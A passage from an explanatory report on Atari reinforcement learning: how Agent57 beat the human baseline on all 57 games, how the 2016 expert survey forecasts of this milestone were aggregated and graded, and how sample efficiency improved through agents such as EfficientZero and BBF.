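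They also split the value function. Never Give Up used one network to estimate the sum of future points and future novelty, which is difficult when one is much larger or more erratic than the other. Agent57 uses two networks with separate weights and adds their estimates:

Q = Q(points) + β × Q(novelty)

Here β is the weight that the current policy gives to novelty. The researchers demonstrated the benefit of using two networks in a small room with one coin, where taking the coin earns a point and ends the game. A policy that seeks points should go straight to the coin, while one that seeks novelty should visit every other square and avoid the coin. As the researchers raised β, a single network struggled to learn both policies, but two networks could. The Atari game Surround has a similar conflict, because trapping the opponent earns a point but ends the round. Never Give Up had played Surround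 no better than at random, but with two networks the score was nearly perfect.

The third change was a controller that decides which policy to use. Never Give Up trained all 32 of its policies equally, even in games that needed little exploration. In Agent57, each of the 256 actors picks a policy at the start of every episode. Half the time it picks at random. Otherwise it averages each policy's score over the actor's last 160 episodes, adds a bonus for policies it has rarely tried, and picks the highest. The controller soon settled on a high discount factor in Skiing. In Gravitar, it began with exploratory policies and later moved to ones that aim for points.

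Finally, they trained the recurrent network on sequences of 160 steps instead of 80. The table shows human-normalized scores for the six games. The R2D2 column is for a variant that the same researchers trained for comparison.

| Game | Random network distillation, 2018 | R2D2 variant | Never Give Up, February 2020 | Agent57, March 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 172% | 48% | 219% | 197% |
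| Venture | 157% | 168% | 143% | 221% |
| Private Eye | 12% | 47% | 144% | 115% |
| Pitfall! | 3% | 3% | 129% | 284% |
| Solaris | 18% | 43% | 33% | 387% |
| Skiing | Not tested | Below 100% | Below 100% | 101% |

Tests of the separate parts suggest that agents beat the human baseline on different games for different reasons. R2D2 with the controller and the wider range of discount factors, but no novelty bonus, beat the baseline on 54 games, missing only Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Private Eye, where rewards are hardest to find. Solaris required no new idea, since doubling the sequence length raised the R2D2 variant's score from about 6,000 points to 52,501, more than four times the human baseline.

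Agent57 passed the baseline on 51 games within its first 5 billion frames, which is about two and a half years of continuous play. Skiing came last, after 78 billion frames, or about 41 years. Even then it was close. Agent57 averaged −4,203 against the human −4,337, a margin of 134 points, and the researchers give a spread of 608 points across six training runs. If this is an ordinary standard deviation, the uncertainty in the average is about 250 points, nearly twice the margin. The lead in Private Eye is also smaller than its uncertainty. Both scores are the highest average the agent reached at any time during training, which makes them slightly flattering, and the tests did not use sticky actions. (*Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) later reported scores with sticky actions for a newer agent, MEME.)

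Agent57 would probably beat the baseline on all 57 games again if the experiment were repeated. There is less doubt that agents could beat the baseline on each game separately, since Never Give Up had a clear lead in Private Eye and R2D2 with the controller averaged −3,851 in Skiing. Whether Agent57 also settled the survey question about "all Atari games" depends on how one reads it.

### A climb or a step?

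The next table follows the best average score in Montezuma's Revenge, leaving out agents that used demonstrations, saved games or game-specific information.

| Year | Best average so far | Share of human baseline | How the agent got it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 778 | 16% | Blob-PROST, a linear learner |
| 2016 | 3,439 | 72% | DQN with pseudo-counts |
| 2017 | 3,439 | 72% | No clear improvement |
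| 2018 | 11,540 | 243% | A novelty bonus that tracks the agent's position |
| 2019 | 11,540 | 243% | No clear improvement |
| 2020 | 11,540 | 243% | Never Give Up and Agent57 scored slightly less |

On a graph, this would look like two steps, each followed by a flat stretch. The 2018 record is the score that Ecoffet and colleagues list for PPO+CoEX, an agent that appeared shortly after random network distillation. The pattern is clearer in Pitfall!, where scores stayed at or below zero until 2020 and then passed the human baseline in one step. One would expect such jumps when an agent must complete a long sequence of actions to earn points, because completing most of the sequence scores no more than completing none of it.

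The size of the 2018 jump depends on which agents are counted. Between DQN's score of zero in February 2015 and the months just before random network distillation appeared in October 2018, the best score without help rose by about 940 points a year. At that rate, reaching Burda and colleagues' 8,152 points would have taken another five years, which is too few for even a moderate discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition. Reaching Go-Explore's 43,763 points would have taken 43 years, and reaching the 666,474 points it scored with game-specific information would have taken about 700, which would be a large discontinuity. But a comparison that allows that much help should also include the demonstration agents in the earlier trend. The best of those had already averaged 41,098 points in May 2018, so Go-Explore's score without game-specific information then looks like a small improvement.

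### What people knew beforehand

People knew early on which games would be difficult. In a 2016 paper, Bellemare and colleagues sorted the Atari games by how hard they were to explore and put seven in the hardest group, where rewards are sparse: Freeway, Gravitar, Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall!, Private Eye, Solaris and Venture. Five of these are among the six hold-outs. A random pick of seven from the 57 standard games would include at least five of the hold-outs about once in 34,000 tries.

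Seeing which games DQN played badly helped them, but low scores alone were a much poorer guide to which games would hold out than knowing why a game was difficult. Their paper also lists ten games in which DQN scored at most 150% of the random-play score, and only three of them (Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Skiing) were hold-outs. Agents soon mastered most of the others, such as Tennis and Time Pilot.

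They missed only one hold-out, Skiing, which they classed as easy to explore. This was reasonable, because a skier who moves at random sees most of the game, but their classification had no category for late rewards. DQN scored far worse than random play in Skiing, which was evidence of a problem other than exploration. A forecaster who combined both lists would have had 14 games, including all six hold-outs.

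The timing was much harder to predict. Brundage's forecast for Montezuma's Revenge was less than a year too early. For the whole suite, anyone extrapolating the number of games on which a single agent beat the baseline would have expected a long wait, because that number was 52 for R2D2 in 2019 and 51 for Never Give Up in February 2020. It reached 57 in March.

A better indicator was that R2D2 and Never Give Up failed on different games and between them had beaten the baseline on all but Solaris and Skiing. In February 2020, a careful reader of both results could have seen that the exploration problem was largely solved, that the two remaining games had late rewards, and that the next task was to combine the two agents. But the reader would have had only a month's notice, and could not have learned from these results that Solaris needed only a longer training sequence.

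## When the surveyed experts' dates came due, 2016 to 2023

Almost four years before Agent57, a survey asked machine learning researchers when programs would beat professional testers at all Atari games. Most expected it to take much longer than it did. How much longer depends on how one combines their answers. The people who later graded the survey also disagreed about whether programs had reached that milestone.

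### The 2016 survey

The Go and StarCraft forecasts discussed earlier also came from this survey. Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at one of two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied in May and June 2016. Respondents were on average somewhat less experienced and less cited than those who didn't reply, though Grace and colleagues considered the differences small. About four in five respondents worked at universities.

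Each respondent received four tasks drawn at random from a list of 32, which ranged from folding laundry to proving theorems. Thirty-eight people answered the Atari question, which asked when programs would "outperform professional game testers on all Atari games using no game-specific knowledge". Its example of a difficult game was Frostbite, which turned out not to be one of the six hold-outs.

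The survey asked when a task would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Respondents were told to ignore whether any laboratory would choose to, so they didn't have to guess how much effort a company like Google would make, a problem that had spoiled many Go forecasts. But this made their answers harder to grade, because nobody can observe what a laboratory could have done. An achievement does prove that a task was feasible, even up to a year earlier. DeepMind presented Agent57 in March 2020, so if Agent57 counts, the task was feasible by about March 2019.

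Grace and colleagues asked about timing in two ways. Half the respondents said how many years until a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The others gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Consistent forecasters should give the same forecast either way, but on most questions those asked for probabilities gave later forecasts than those asked for years.

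The Atari answers show this only in part. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists median answers of a 50% chance after ten years, both from people asked for dates and from people asked for probabilities. But the first group gave a 90% chance after 15 years, while the second gave only 60% after 20. Nobody knew which way of asking produced better forecasts, so Grace and colleagues weighted the two equally.

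### One set of answers, three dates

The simplest summary of the Atari answers is the median of ten years, which points to mid-2026. Grace and colleagues' paper instead gives 8.8 years, or early 2025. They first turned each person's three answers into a curve that shows the probability rising over time. They used a gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers. The scale stretches the curve in time, so doubling it doubles every date. A larger shape moves the curve later and makes the forecast more precise relative to its date. Having fitted a curve to each person's answers, they averaged everybody's probabilities for each year, and the average passed 50% after 8.8 years. (The paper's table calls this figure a median, but it is the midpoint of the averaged curve, not the middle respondent's answer.)

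In *Forecasting AI Progress*, a 2022 paper with the same main title as the research agenda mentioned earlier, Baobao Zhang and colleagues reanalysed the 2016 answers and got late 2033. They also fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers, but then took the medians of the shape and scale parameters separately and drew one curve from those two values.

Three invented respondents show how far apart these methods can be:

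| | Shape | Scale | Even chance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First respondent | 1 | 10 years | 7 years |
| Second respondent | 5 | 2 years | 9 years |
| Third respondent | 5 | 10 years | 47 years |

The median date is 9 years away, and the average of the three curves reaches 50% after about 13 years. Combining the median shape (5) with the median scale (10 years) reproduces the third respondent's curve and gives 47 years, even though two of the three people expected less than ten.

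Something similar probably happened with the Atari answers. Late 2033 is a little over 17 years after the survey, but about three-quarters of the people who were asked for a date gave one within about 14 years for an even chance. Zhang and colleagues chose this method because earlier research had found that it gave more accurate forecasts and was less sensitive to extreme answers. The choice of method often makes little difference. The two curve methods give dates less than a year apart for StarCraft, but more than eight years apart for Atari.

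| Method | Even chance by | How long after Agent57 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of everyone's curves | Early 2025 | 5 years |
| Median answer | Mid-2026 | 6 years |
| Curve from median shape and scale | Late 2033 | 13½ years |

All three dates are too late, but they don't show how much probability the respondents gave to an early success. Zhang and colleagues also recalculated the averaged curve, which reached 25% in the second half of 2019 and so gave a little over a 25% chance that the task would be feasible by March 2020. Their own curve didn't reach 25% until 2027, and the dates they published for it imply a chance of about 2% by March 2020. If Agent57 counts as a success, the first forecast gets a Brier score of about 0.5 and the second about 0.96. The first would count as a moderate miss and the second as a terrible one, although both curves summarize the same answers.

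### Asked again in 2019

Zhang and colleagues ran their own survey in September and October 2019. Some respondents received a corrected version in March 2020 because the first had left out questions. They asked when each milestone would be "achieved and made public", which is easier to check than when it would become feasible. This wording should have made forecasts later, since it takes time to do something after it becomes possible. An earlier date would therefore show that researchers had become more optimistic.

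For Atari, the new date was early 2024, about four and a half years after most people had answered. Agent57 reached the milestone within five to six months of their answers. By that time R2D2 had beaten the human baseline on 52 of the 57 games.

Some respondents were much closer. Fifteen people estimated the chance that the milestone would be reached within one year. Their median answer was 10%, but the average was 31%, and about a quarter said 60% or more. A forecaster who knew about R2D2 could reasonably have said 60%, although R2D2's results alone gave little idea of how long the last five games would take.

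The estimated change in researchers' forecasts since 2016 again depends on the method. Zhang and colleagues' preferred curve moved more than nine years earlier, from late 2033 to early 2024, while the averaged curve moved a bit over two years earlier, from early 2025 to the start of 2023. Atari was one of three milestones for which they found a statistically significant shift, but only on one of their two tests.

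Three people answered the Atari question in both surveys. In 2016 their combined forecast was the spring of 2019, almost exactly when the task became feasible if feasibility is dated to a year before Agent57. In 2019, they said late 2021. Three people are far too few to show skill, but their answers show that an accurate date was conceivable in 2016.

### Had it happened?

On 1 April 2020, just after DeepMind announced Agent57, Katja Grace, who had led the 2016 survey, judged it more likely than not that the task was now feasible. She checked whether the agent had beaten professional testers, whether it had used game-specific knowledge, whether 57 games were enough, and whether anything else was wrong with the result.

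The number of games was the most obvious problem. Grace guessed that most respondents had taken "all Atari games" to mean the standard suite, or at most the games for the Atari 2600. Even on the broader reading, she thought a well-resourced laboratory could probably extend the result to every Atari 2600 game within a year, which would be enough to meet the definition of "feasible".

She also believed that Agent57 used no game-specific knowledge in any likely sense of the phrase, but invited people who knew more about the technical details to comment. DeepMind did tune Never Give Up on two of the games, which complicates this slightly, but that helps much less than a map or a recording of a human player would.

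Agent57's leads in Skiing and Private Eye were uncertain, but other DeepMind agents had clearer leads in both games. The survey question didn't say that one agent had to win every game, so a laboratory could have passed by using its best program for each.

Zhang and colleagues counted the milestone as achieved in March 2020. Their wording made this easier, since it required only a public result and specified that the system had to learn without human demonstrations. But it still covered "all Atari games", so they too must have accepted the 57 games as sufficient.

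In the Rethink Priorities check, Patrick Levermore (2023) marked the task as not achieved by February 2023. He counted a task as feasible only if a laboratory had publicly done it, and he acknowledged that this rule would miss some feasible tasks and that his verdicts were somewhat subjective. If "all Atari games" means every game for the console, his verdict follows from his rule, because beating testers on 57 games falls short of that. But this reading relies heavily on the word "all" and gives very little weight to the survey's definition of feasible, so Grace's verdict fits the question better.

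### Testers and record holders

The verdict also depends on which humans the program has to beat. Grace noticed that the testers were probably not top players, since a quick search turned up higher scores for several games. Toromanoff and colleagues had made this objection in 2019, when they compared human world records with the scores of agents that researchers had called superhuman. Rainbow's median score of 223% is about a twentieth of the median record of 4,400%.

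Later agents closed much of this gap. Agent57's median of 1,933% is a bit under half of the median record, and MuZero's 2,382% is a bit over half. These comparisons are rough because the median agent score and the median record can come from different games. The gap remained very large in some games, such as Montezuma's Revenge, where Agent57 scored less than 1% of the human record. Go-Explore had beaten that record, but it used game-specific information and saved games.

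Playing time explains part of the difference, because the testers had to stop after five minutes, while a record holder can keep adding points for hours in a game without a natural end. Still, the records show that an agent can beat the tester on every game and play some of them far worse than the best humans.

This doesn't change the answer to the survey question, whose standard was professional game testers, but it may explain why Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, also listed the Atari milestone as unachieved. He paraphrased it as beating "the best human Atari players", and by that standard he was right. But the respondents were asked about an easier task, so their forecast of 2026 should be compared with the date when programs could do that task.

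### Scoring all 32 tasks

One milestone isn't enough to judge whether the respondents were good forecasters, so Levermore scored their forecasts for all 32 milestones. He used the answers from people who had been asked for dates and checked what probability they had given to each milestone within five and a half years. Under the survey's definition, a laboratory then had another year to reach the milestone, so the deadline was February 2023.

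The respondents had given only three dates for each milestone, so he rounded each forecast down to the last probability whose date had passed. For example, the median forecasts for the Atari task were a 10% chance within five years and a 50% chance within ten, so he counted the forecast as 10%. He judged that ten of the 32 milestones had happened, and estimated that the respondents had expected about nine. Their Brier score was 0.21, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% to everything.

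This score can be recomputed from his table. Six milestones forecast at 10% happened, and each adds 0.81 to the total. The seven forecasts of 50% add 0.25 each, whatever the outcome. The remaining 19 forecasts add 0.01 each, because 18 were 10% for milestones that didn't happen and one was 90% for a milestone that did. The total is 6.80, which divided by the 32 forecasts gives 0.21.

If Atari counts as achieved, its contribution rises from 0.01 to 0.81. The total becomes 7.60 and the Brier score 0.24, so changing this one disputed verdict removes about two-thirds of the respondents' lead over someone who always says 50%. Levermore's score had already risen once, from 0.19, when he decided that programs could now explain their moves in games, another milestone with a 10% forecast. His change of mind about StarCraft had no effect on the score, because that forecast was 50%.

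A tougher comparison is with a constant forecast of 31% for every milestone, the share that came true by Levermore's count. That would score 0.215, almost the same as the respondents' 0.213. With Atari counted as achieved, a constant forecast of 34% would score 0.226, better than the respondents' 0.238. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the respondents, because nobody knew in 2016 how many milestones would be reached, and rounding down makes their forecasts look more pessimistic than they were. But it suggests that they had only a little ability to tell which milestones would come first.

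Levermore was more positive. He randomly shuffled the forecasts among the milestones once and got a score of 0.31, which he took as slight evidence that the respondents knew which areas would progress fastest. But the average score over all possible shuffles of his rounded probabilities is about 0.27, so the respondents' advantage over shuffled forecasts was smaller than he thought.

He also tested whether they would have done better by expecting everything sooner or later.

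| Change to every forecast date | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times later | 0.26 or 0.27 (he gives both) |
| 1.2 times later | 0.25 |
| None | 0.21 |
| 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 |
| 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 |

He concluded that the respondents had been fairly accurate about the overall pace. The evidence against later dates is weaker than the table suggests, because it depends on how probabilities are rounded. His scores for later dates can be reproduced only if a milestone gets a probability of zero when even its 10% date falls after the five and a half years. If it gets 10% instead, the rule he describes for his main score, moving every date 1.5 times later gives a score of about 0.24. That is only slightly worse than the original forecasts' score, and no worse than their score if Atari counts as achieved.

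Zhang and colleagues got a similar result for the overall pace with a stricter count. They found that only two of the 2016 milestones, Atari and poker, had been achieved by January 2022, while the respondents' curves implied about four. A gap of two could easily arise by chance. The respondents therefore predicted Atari years too late but, if anything, predicted the rest of the list slightly too early.

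### Games behind, text and code ahead

Levermore wrote that AI had progressed faster than the respondents expected in text generation and coding, and more slowly in game playing and robotics. His table supports this for games, text and coding. Seven milestones were about playing games, including two about learning Atari or an unfamiliar game from very little play. The respondents' probabilities, as he rounded them, implied that between two and three of the seven would be met, but he counted only poker. Five milestones were about writing simple code, answering questions and writing a school essay. The probabilities implied that about one of these would be met, and he counted four.

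The result for games depends partly on whether Atari counts. If it does, two of the seven game milestones happened, which is close to what the respondents expected. Atari came years before the date by which they gave it an even chance.

Some of the other games may have lagged for lack of effort. The respondents had given a 90% chance that a program would beat the best human players at Angry Birds within six years, but none had. Zhang and colleagues note that university groups with modest computing power had won most of the annual Angry Birds competitions. They suggest that the task may have been feasible but that no large laboratory had tried it, although the competition organizers suspected that deep learning was badly suited to the game. If lack of effort was the reason, the forecast was right by the survey's definition, but published results could not show it.

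### The 2022 and 2023 surveys

AI Impacts repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same questions. Alexander was initially impressed by the 2016 respondents, whose dates by his count were too early for six milestones and too late for six. The 2022 answers made him doubt that the 2016 respondents had known much. By his count, nine milestones happened before the dates given in 2022 and none happened after.

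Programs had reached several of the 2022 survey's milestones before it went out. A poker program beat top professionals in 2019, the year the 2016 respondents had expected, but the 2022 respondents put this milestone in 2027. They expected programs to write simple Python code in 2025, four years after Alexander thinks programs could do it. Their median date for the Atari milestone was 2027, but if Agent57 counts, a program had reached it more than two years before the survey.

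Alexander considered whether this was an unfair trick, since people may assume that nobody would ask them to predict something that has already happened. He therefore looked at five milestones that he says ChatGPT met three months after the survey. Respondents had expected these to take four to ten years. This is a good check, but the five errors are not independent, because anyone who failed to foresee ChatGPT would have got all five wrong.

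He suspects that respondents pick a number of years that sounds right for a problem of a given difficulty, whatever the current date. Someone who always says "six years" about moderately hard problems will be right if asked six years before the solution and wrong if asked the month before. If people did only this, every date would have moved six years later between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The median date moved three years. The Atari date moved one year, from 2026 to 2027, so the 2022 respondents weren't simply repeating the ten-year forecast from 2016. But if they knew about Agent57, they evidently didn't think it had already reached the Atari milestone.

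The third survey, in late 2023, was much larger. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, received answers from 2,778 researchers, about 250 for each task, and kept every task from 2016 whether or not they thought it had been achieved. The Atari task is not among the six they list as expected to take more than ten years, so the combined forecast gave it at least an even chance of being achieved by 2033. On average, forecasts for the 32 original tasks were one year earlier than in 2022.

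The later Atari dates are hard to interpret because of how the surveys asked for them. A respondent who thought Agent57 had already reached the milestone could answer zero years, and Alexander reports that a few people did answer zero for milestones that had been reached. The others may not have heard of Agent57, may have wanted a program that could play every Atari game, or may have assumed that a question about the future must be about something that had not happened yet.

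## Learning from less play, 2018 to 2026

Agent57 played Skiing for the equivalent of about 41 years before it outscored a games tester who had practised for about two hours. An agent can score higher by learning better or by playing more, and records like this mix the two. To separate them, we have to look at sample efficiency, which is how little play an agent needs to reach a given score.

### How much of the progress was extra play

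Florian Dorner, a researcher at ETH Zurich, measured both kinds of progress in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021), using results published up to August 2020. The largest amount of play per game had grown 450-fold in about five years, from DQN's 200 million frames to 90 billion, doubling about every seven months. Training had still become faster. DQN took nine and a half days to process its 200 million frames, while MuZero, with many more processors, processed 20 billion in 12 hours.

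The best median score on the 57 games doubled about every 12 months among agents with no limit on play, but only every 23 months among agents limited to 200 million frames. Dorner concluded that roughly half of the progress came from extra play, and the rest from better methods and more computation per frame. He warned that he had few data points for either rate. Still, the rates support Bellemare's complaint about Ape-X that record scores partly reflect how much equipment a laboratory has.

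He then held the score fixed and used published training curves, which show an agent's score as its play increases, to find how many frames each agent had needed to reach that score. The first column of results gives his main estimates of how long the necessary play took to halve, and the second gives the range across the four ways he tried to fit a trend.

| Median score to match | Halving time | Range across fitting methods |
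|---|---|---|
| DQN | 11 months | 8 to 12 months |
| Double DQN | 10 months | 7 to 13 months |
| Dueling network | 15 months | 14 to 17 months |
| Distributional DQN | 18 months | 1 to 43 months |

The last row provides almost no evidence of a trend, because the record for matching distributional DQN changed only once in three years. The estimate for DQN is much more reliable, but it may somewhat overstate the rate of progress. Training curves rarely reached the best scores reported in the same papers, and the shortfall was unusually large for DQN, so the curves make this earliest agent look worse than it was.

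A smooth exponential also doesn't show the stall of 2016. Distributional DQN appeared more than a year and a half after the dueling network and was only marginally more efficient. Dorner suggested that researchers had used up the easy improvements in 2015 and needed a new idea, which distributional learning then supplied. Progress on the full suite may have stalled again, since the most efficient agent he could measure dated from 2018. But he had no training curves for MuZero, a version of which reached a median of 731% within 200 million frames in 2019, more than three times Rainbow's score with the same amount of play.

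The biggest problem with the trend is that most of these researchers weren't trying to reduce how much play their agents needed. Atari frames are easy to generate, so they tuned their agents for the highest final score. When two groups retuned Rainbow for short training in 2019 and 2020, mainly by making it learn more often from each stored step, it became more than ten times as efficient at low amounts of play. Researchers could have done this in 2017. Part of the measured trend therefore reflects a change in researchers' goals, and that kind of gain is hard to repeat.

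The trend also cannot continue indefinitely. If the play needed to match DQN kept halving every 11 months, a single frame would be enough by about 2040. Dorner made the same point about a simulated walking task, where his trend would reach a single observation within six and a half years.

### Two hours of play

The Atari 100k benchmark, which a team led by Łukasz Kaiser introduced in 2019, contributed a lot to the change in what researchers wanted. It gives an agent 100,000 decisions, or 400,000 frames, in each of 26 Atari games. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) converts this to 1.85 hours of play, about as long as the games tester practised, whereas DQN had 500 times as much.

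Kaiser's team also built the first agent for it, SimPLe, which learns to predict the next screen from the recent screens and the chosen action. It then practises inside its own predictions, which requires no play in the real game. Its median score was 14% of the human baseline. The retuned Rainbow reached 20% without any such model, so at first it wasn't clear that learning a model of the game reduced the amount of play needed.

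The following scores come from Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, who introduced an agent called EfficientZero.

| Agent | Frames of play per game | Mean, 26 games | Median, 26 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe, 2019 | 400,000 | 44% | 14% |
| Rainbow, retuned, 2020 | 400,000 | 26% | 20% |
| DrQ, 2020 | 400,000 | 36% | 27% |
| SPR, 2020 | 400,000 | 70% | 42% |
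| MuZero, retested in 2021 | 400,000 | 56% | 23% |
| EfficientZero, 2021 | 400,000 | 194% | 109% |
| DQN, 2015 | 200 million | 220% | 96% |

DrQ gets more out of each screen by training on slightly altered copies of it. SPR does this too, and also learns to predict how its internal description of the screen will change over the next few steps. With these additions, SPR had reached triple SimPLe's median score by 2020, and EfficientZero then more than doubled SPR's median.

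### From MuZero to EfficientZero

EfficientZero is a modified version of MuZero, which looks ahead by searching, as AlphaGo does, but isn't given the rules of the game. AlphaGo could use the rules of Go to compute the position each move would lead to. An Atari agent has no rules for computing what the screen will look like after it pushes the joystick left, so MuZero learns a model and searches in that.

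One network turns the current screen into a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers. A second takes a hidden state and an action and produces the next hidden state. Others estimate the immediate reward, the total reward still to come, and how promising each action is. From the current hidden state, the program explores a tree of imagined futures. At each point in the tree it follows the action with the highest value of

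Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

where Q is the search's current estimate of the action's value, P is the probability that the network gives the action, N(s, a) is how often the search has tried it there, and N(s) is the number of tries for all actions together. The factor c grows slowly as the search goes on. Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 16 tries, 12 with the left action and four with the right. Left has a value of 0.5 and a probability of 0.6, for a total of 0.5 + 0.6 × 4/13 = 0.68. Right has a value of 0.4 and a probability of 0.4, for a total of 0.4 + 0.4 × 4/5 = 0.72. The search tries right next, although left looks better so far, because it has looked at right much less. At the end, the numbers of tries usually describe a better way of playing than the network's own probabilities, so MuZero trains the network to imitate them.

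MuZero trains its networks only to predict rewards, values and the results of the search, so nothing requires their hidden states to resemble the game. This works with billions of frames, but Ye and colleagues found three reasons why it fails with 400,000.

The most important problem is that a reward is a single number and usually zero, so the model learns very little from it. EfficientZero therefore also compares the hidden state it predicted with the one it computes from the screen that followed. This gives it at least a few hundred numbers to learn from at every step, even when the reward is zero. When Ye and colleagues removed this comparison, the median human-normalized score fell from 109% to 34%.

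The exact timing of rewards is also hard to predict. If the ball in Pong is flying past a paddle that isn't moving, anyone can see that the player is about to lose a point, but not on exactly which frame. MuZero predicts the reward at each step, and its errors add up as it predicts further ahead. EfficientZero instead predicts the total reward over the next several steps, so small errors in timing matter less. Without this change, the median was 55%.

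An agent that plays little also has to reuse old recordings, made when it played worse. In MuZero, the training target for a situation includes the rewards that followed in the recording, and these may reflect mistakes the agent would no longer make. EfficientZero uses fewer rewards from older recordings and runs a new search from the point where those rewards end. Without this correction, the median was about 84%.

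The losses from removing each change separately add up to 154 points, but all three changes together raised MuZero's median by only 86. Each change helped more when the others were present. As with Rainbow, the separate effects would not have predicted the combined agent's performance well.

EfficientZero needs less play partly because it uses more computation on the play it gets. In an online discussion of the paper (gwern 2021, *EfficientZero*), one commenter cited a training time of seven hours on four graphics processors for every 100,000 training steps. Another objected that "500 times less data" is a comparison with a six-year-old agent. gwern, who writes about AI research, guessed that the unmodified MuZero would need nearly four times as much play to match EfficientZero, assuming that scores rise in proportion to play. That estimate is a better measure of the paper's own contribution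 than the 500-fold figure, and it is still large.

### Was EfficientZero on the trend?

EfficientZero appeared at the end of October 2021, more than a year after Dorner's data ended, so it can test his trend. DQN needed 200 million frames in February 2015. If the number of frames needed halved every 11 months, an agent 80 months later would need about 1.3 million to match DQN. EfficientZero needed 0.4 million at most, since its median on the 26 games was higher than DQN's on the same games. The trend would have reached 0.4 million in the spring of 2023, so EfficientZero was about a year and a half early, which is far too little for even a moderate discontinuity. A forecaster who had extended Dorner's trend would have overestimated the amount of play needed by a factor of about three, after a 500-fold improvement. That seems good for medium-term forecasting by the standards of this field.

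The smaller set of games weakens this result. Dorner fitted his trend to all 57 games, and the 26 are easier on the whole, with a DQN median of 96% compared with 79% on the full suite. They include only one of the six games that took longest to beat, Private Eye, where EfficientZero scored 0.1% of the human baseline. To match DQN's median on the full suite, EfficientZero would have to score at least 79% on 15 of the 31 games it didn't play, which include the other five. It might manage that, but we can't tell from the published scores. Aitchison and colleagues estimated the 57-game median from only five games, but they picked those five for the purpose.

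The median of 109% is also fragile. EfficientZero beat the tester on 14 of the 26 games, often by a wide margin, and scored below 30% on nine, with only three in between. If it had failed at two more games as badly as it did at Private Eye, its median would have been about 60%. The claim that it learns as efficiently as a person is therefore fair for about half of these games, but badly wrong for a third of them.

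### After EfficientZero

The next well-known result was BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster") in 2023, which estimates action values as DQN does, but with a much larger network. The leaderboard site Codesota's *Atari 2600* lists its mean as 225% and its median as 92%, which puts BBF ahead of EfficientZero on the mean and behind on the median. It also lists BBF's interquartile mean, the average after dropping the top and bottom quarter of results, as 104.5%. Averaging the middle 14 of EfficientZero's 26 game scores gives about 105%. By this rough comparison, BBF matched EfficientZero without using a tree search.

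*EfficientZero V2* (2024) extended the original agent to tasks with continuous controls, such as moving a robot's joints. In July 2025, *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* still named it the Atari 100k record holder. Many other agents from this period learn a model of the game but don't search in it. According to Codesota, Simulus was the first of these to reach a human-level median, and it beat the baseline on 13 games, one fewer than EfficientZero in 2021.

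Work on the benchmark continued in 2026, though much of it wasn't aimed at the overall record. *From Observations to Events* (2026) compares its new agents with Simulus and other agents that learn a model of the game. *NASDAQ* (2026) reports average scores of 17 in Breakout and 1,320 in Asterix, where EfficientZero had scored 414 and 25,558.

*Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (November 2026) combined BBF with MeanQ, a method that averages the estimates of several networks. In the maze game Alien, the average score rose from 1,092 to 1,205, but the spread between runs was 221 points, so the gain could be luck. In Amidar, the average rose from 214 to 292. After two hours of play, these scores were still only about 15% and 16% of the human baseline, though roughly twice EfficientZero's.

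It is hard to tell whether Dorner's trend has continued. The trend implies that by December 2026 an agent should match DQN after about 26,000 frames, or seven minutes of play. But it concerns how much play agents need to reach a given score, while papers on Atari 100k report the scores agents reach after a fixed amount of play. Dorner had asked researchers to report how much play their agents needed to reach earlier agents' scores, which would have answered the question. The scores of BBF and Simulus, at least, show no sign of another leap like the one in 2021.

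### Twenty minutes

In the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues asked when a program with no game-specific knowledge would "outperform human novices on 50% of Atari games after only 20 minutes" of play. Thirty-three people answered, and their combined forecast gave an even chance of this within 6.6 years, or by around the start of 2023. The AI forecaster Matthew Barnett noted under gwern's post that the forecast depended heavily on how the question was asked. Answers to one form gave an even chance within five years, while answers to the other left a 25% chance that it would take at least 20.

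Twenty minutes is 72,000 frames, less than a fifth of what Atari 100k allows. gwern estimated that EfficientZero would by then reach about 30% of the tester's score, and thought that a novice could plausibly do no better. But he scaled down the mean, which a few very high scores dominate, whereas the question is about half of the games. Scaling down the median similarly gives about 20%. Both estimates assume that scores rise steadily from the first minute, which is only a guess.

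Nobody defined "novice", either. Someone who had never played the game would be easy to beat. By 2012 even linear learners had outscored a beginner on several games, though they had practised far more than the beginner. Twenty minutes of practice would make that person much harder to beat, since *Human learning in Atari* reports that people learn to play these games well within minutes.

Atari 100k also has only 26 games, while half of the standard suite is 29. If "Atari games" means the standard suite, an agent could beat novices at every game in the benchmark without meeting the condition.

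Levermore counted the task as not achieved by February 2023, shortly after the forecast date. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues still listed it among the tasks with at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years. None of the results described here compares an agent with novices after 20 minutes on 29 games, so they can't settle whether the task has been achieved. Still, it was probably feasible, in the survey's sense, by late 2026. If Dorner's trend had continued, agents would have matched DQN after 20 minutes of play by August 2025, and DQN's level is well above what most first-time players would reach. The task's wording also doesn't clearly rule out a program that has already trained on other games, which would make the task easier. But this inference relies on a trend that may have slowed, so the 2023 forecast can't yet be marked right or wrong.

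A small play-money prediction market has a similar problem. In Manifold's *When will SOTA for Atari 100k pass human median and mean score*, traders bet on when an agent will pass both marks across all 57 games with only 100,000 decisions on each. They put more than half of the probability on dates before 2025 and at most 2% on each later period. EfficientZero passed both marks across 26 games in 2021, but the market can't resolve on that result, and researchers who want to compare their agents with earlier ones have little reason to run the other 31.

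## Did success at Atari mean general ability?

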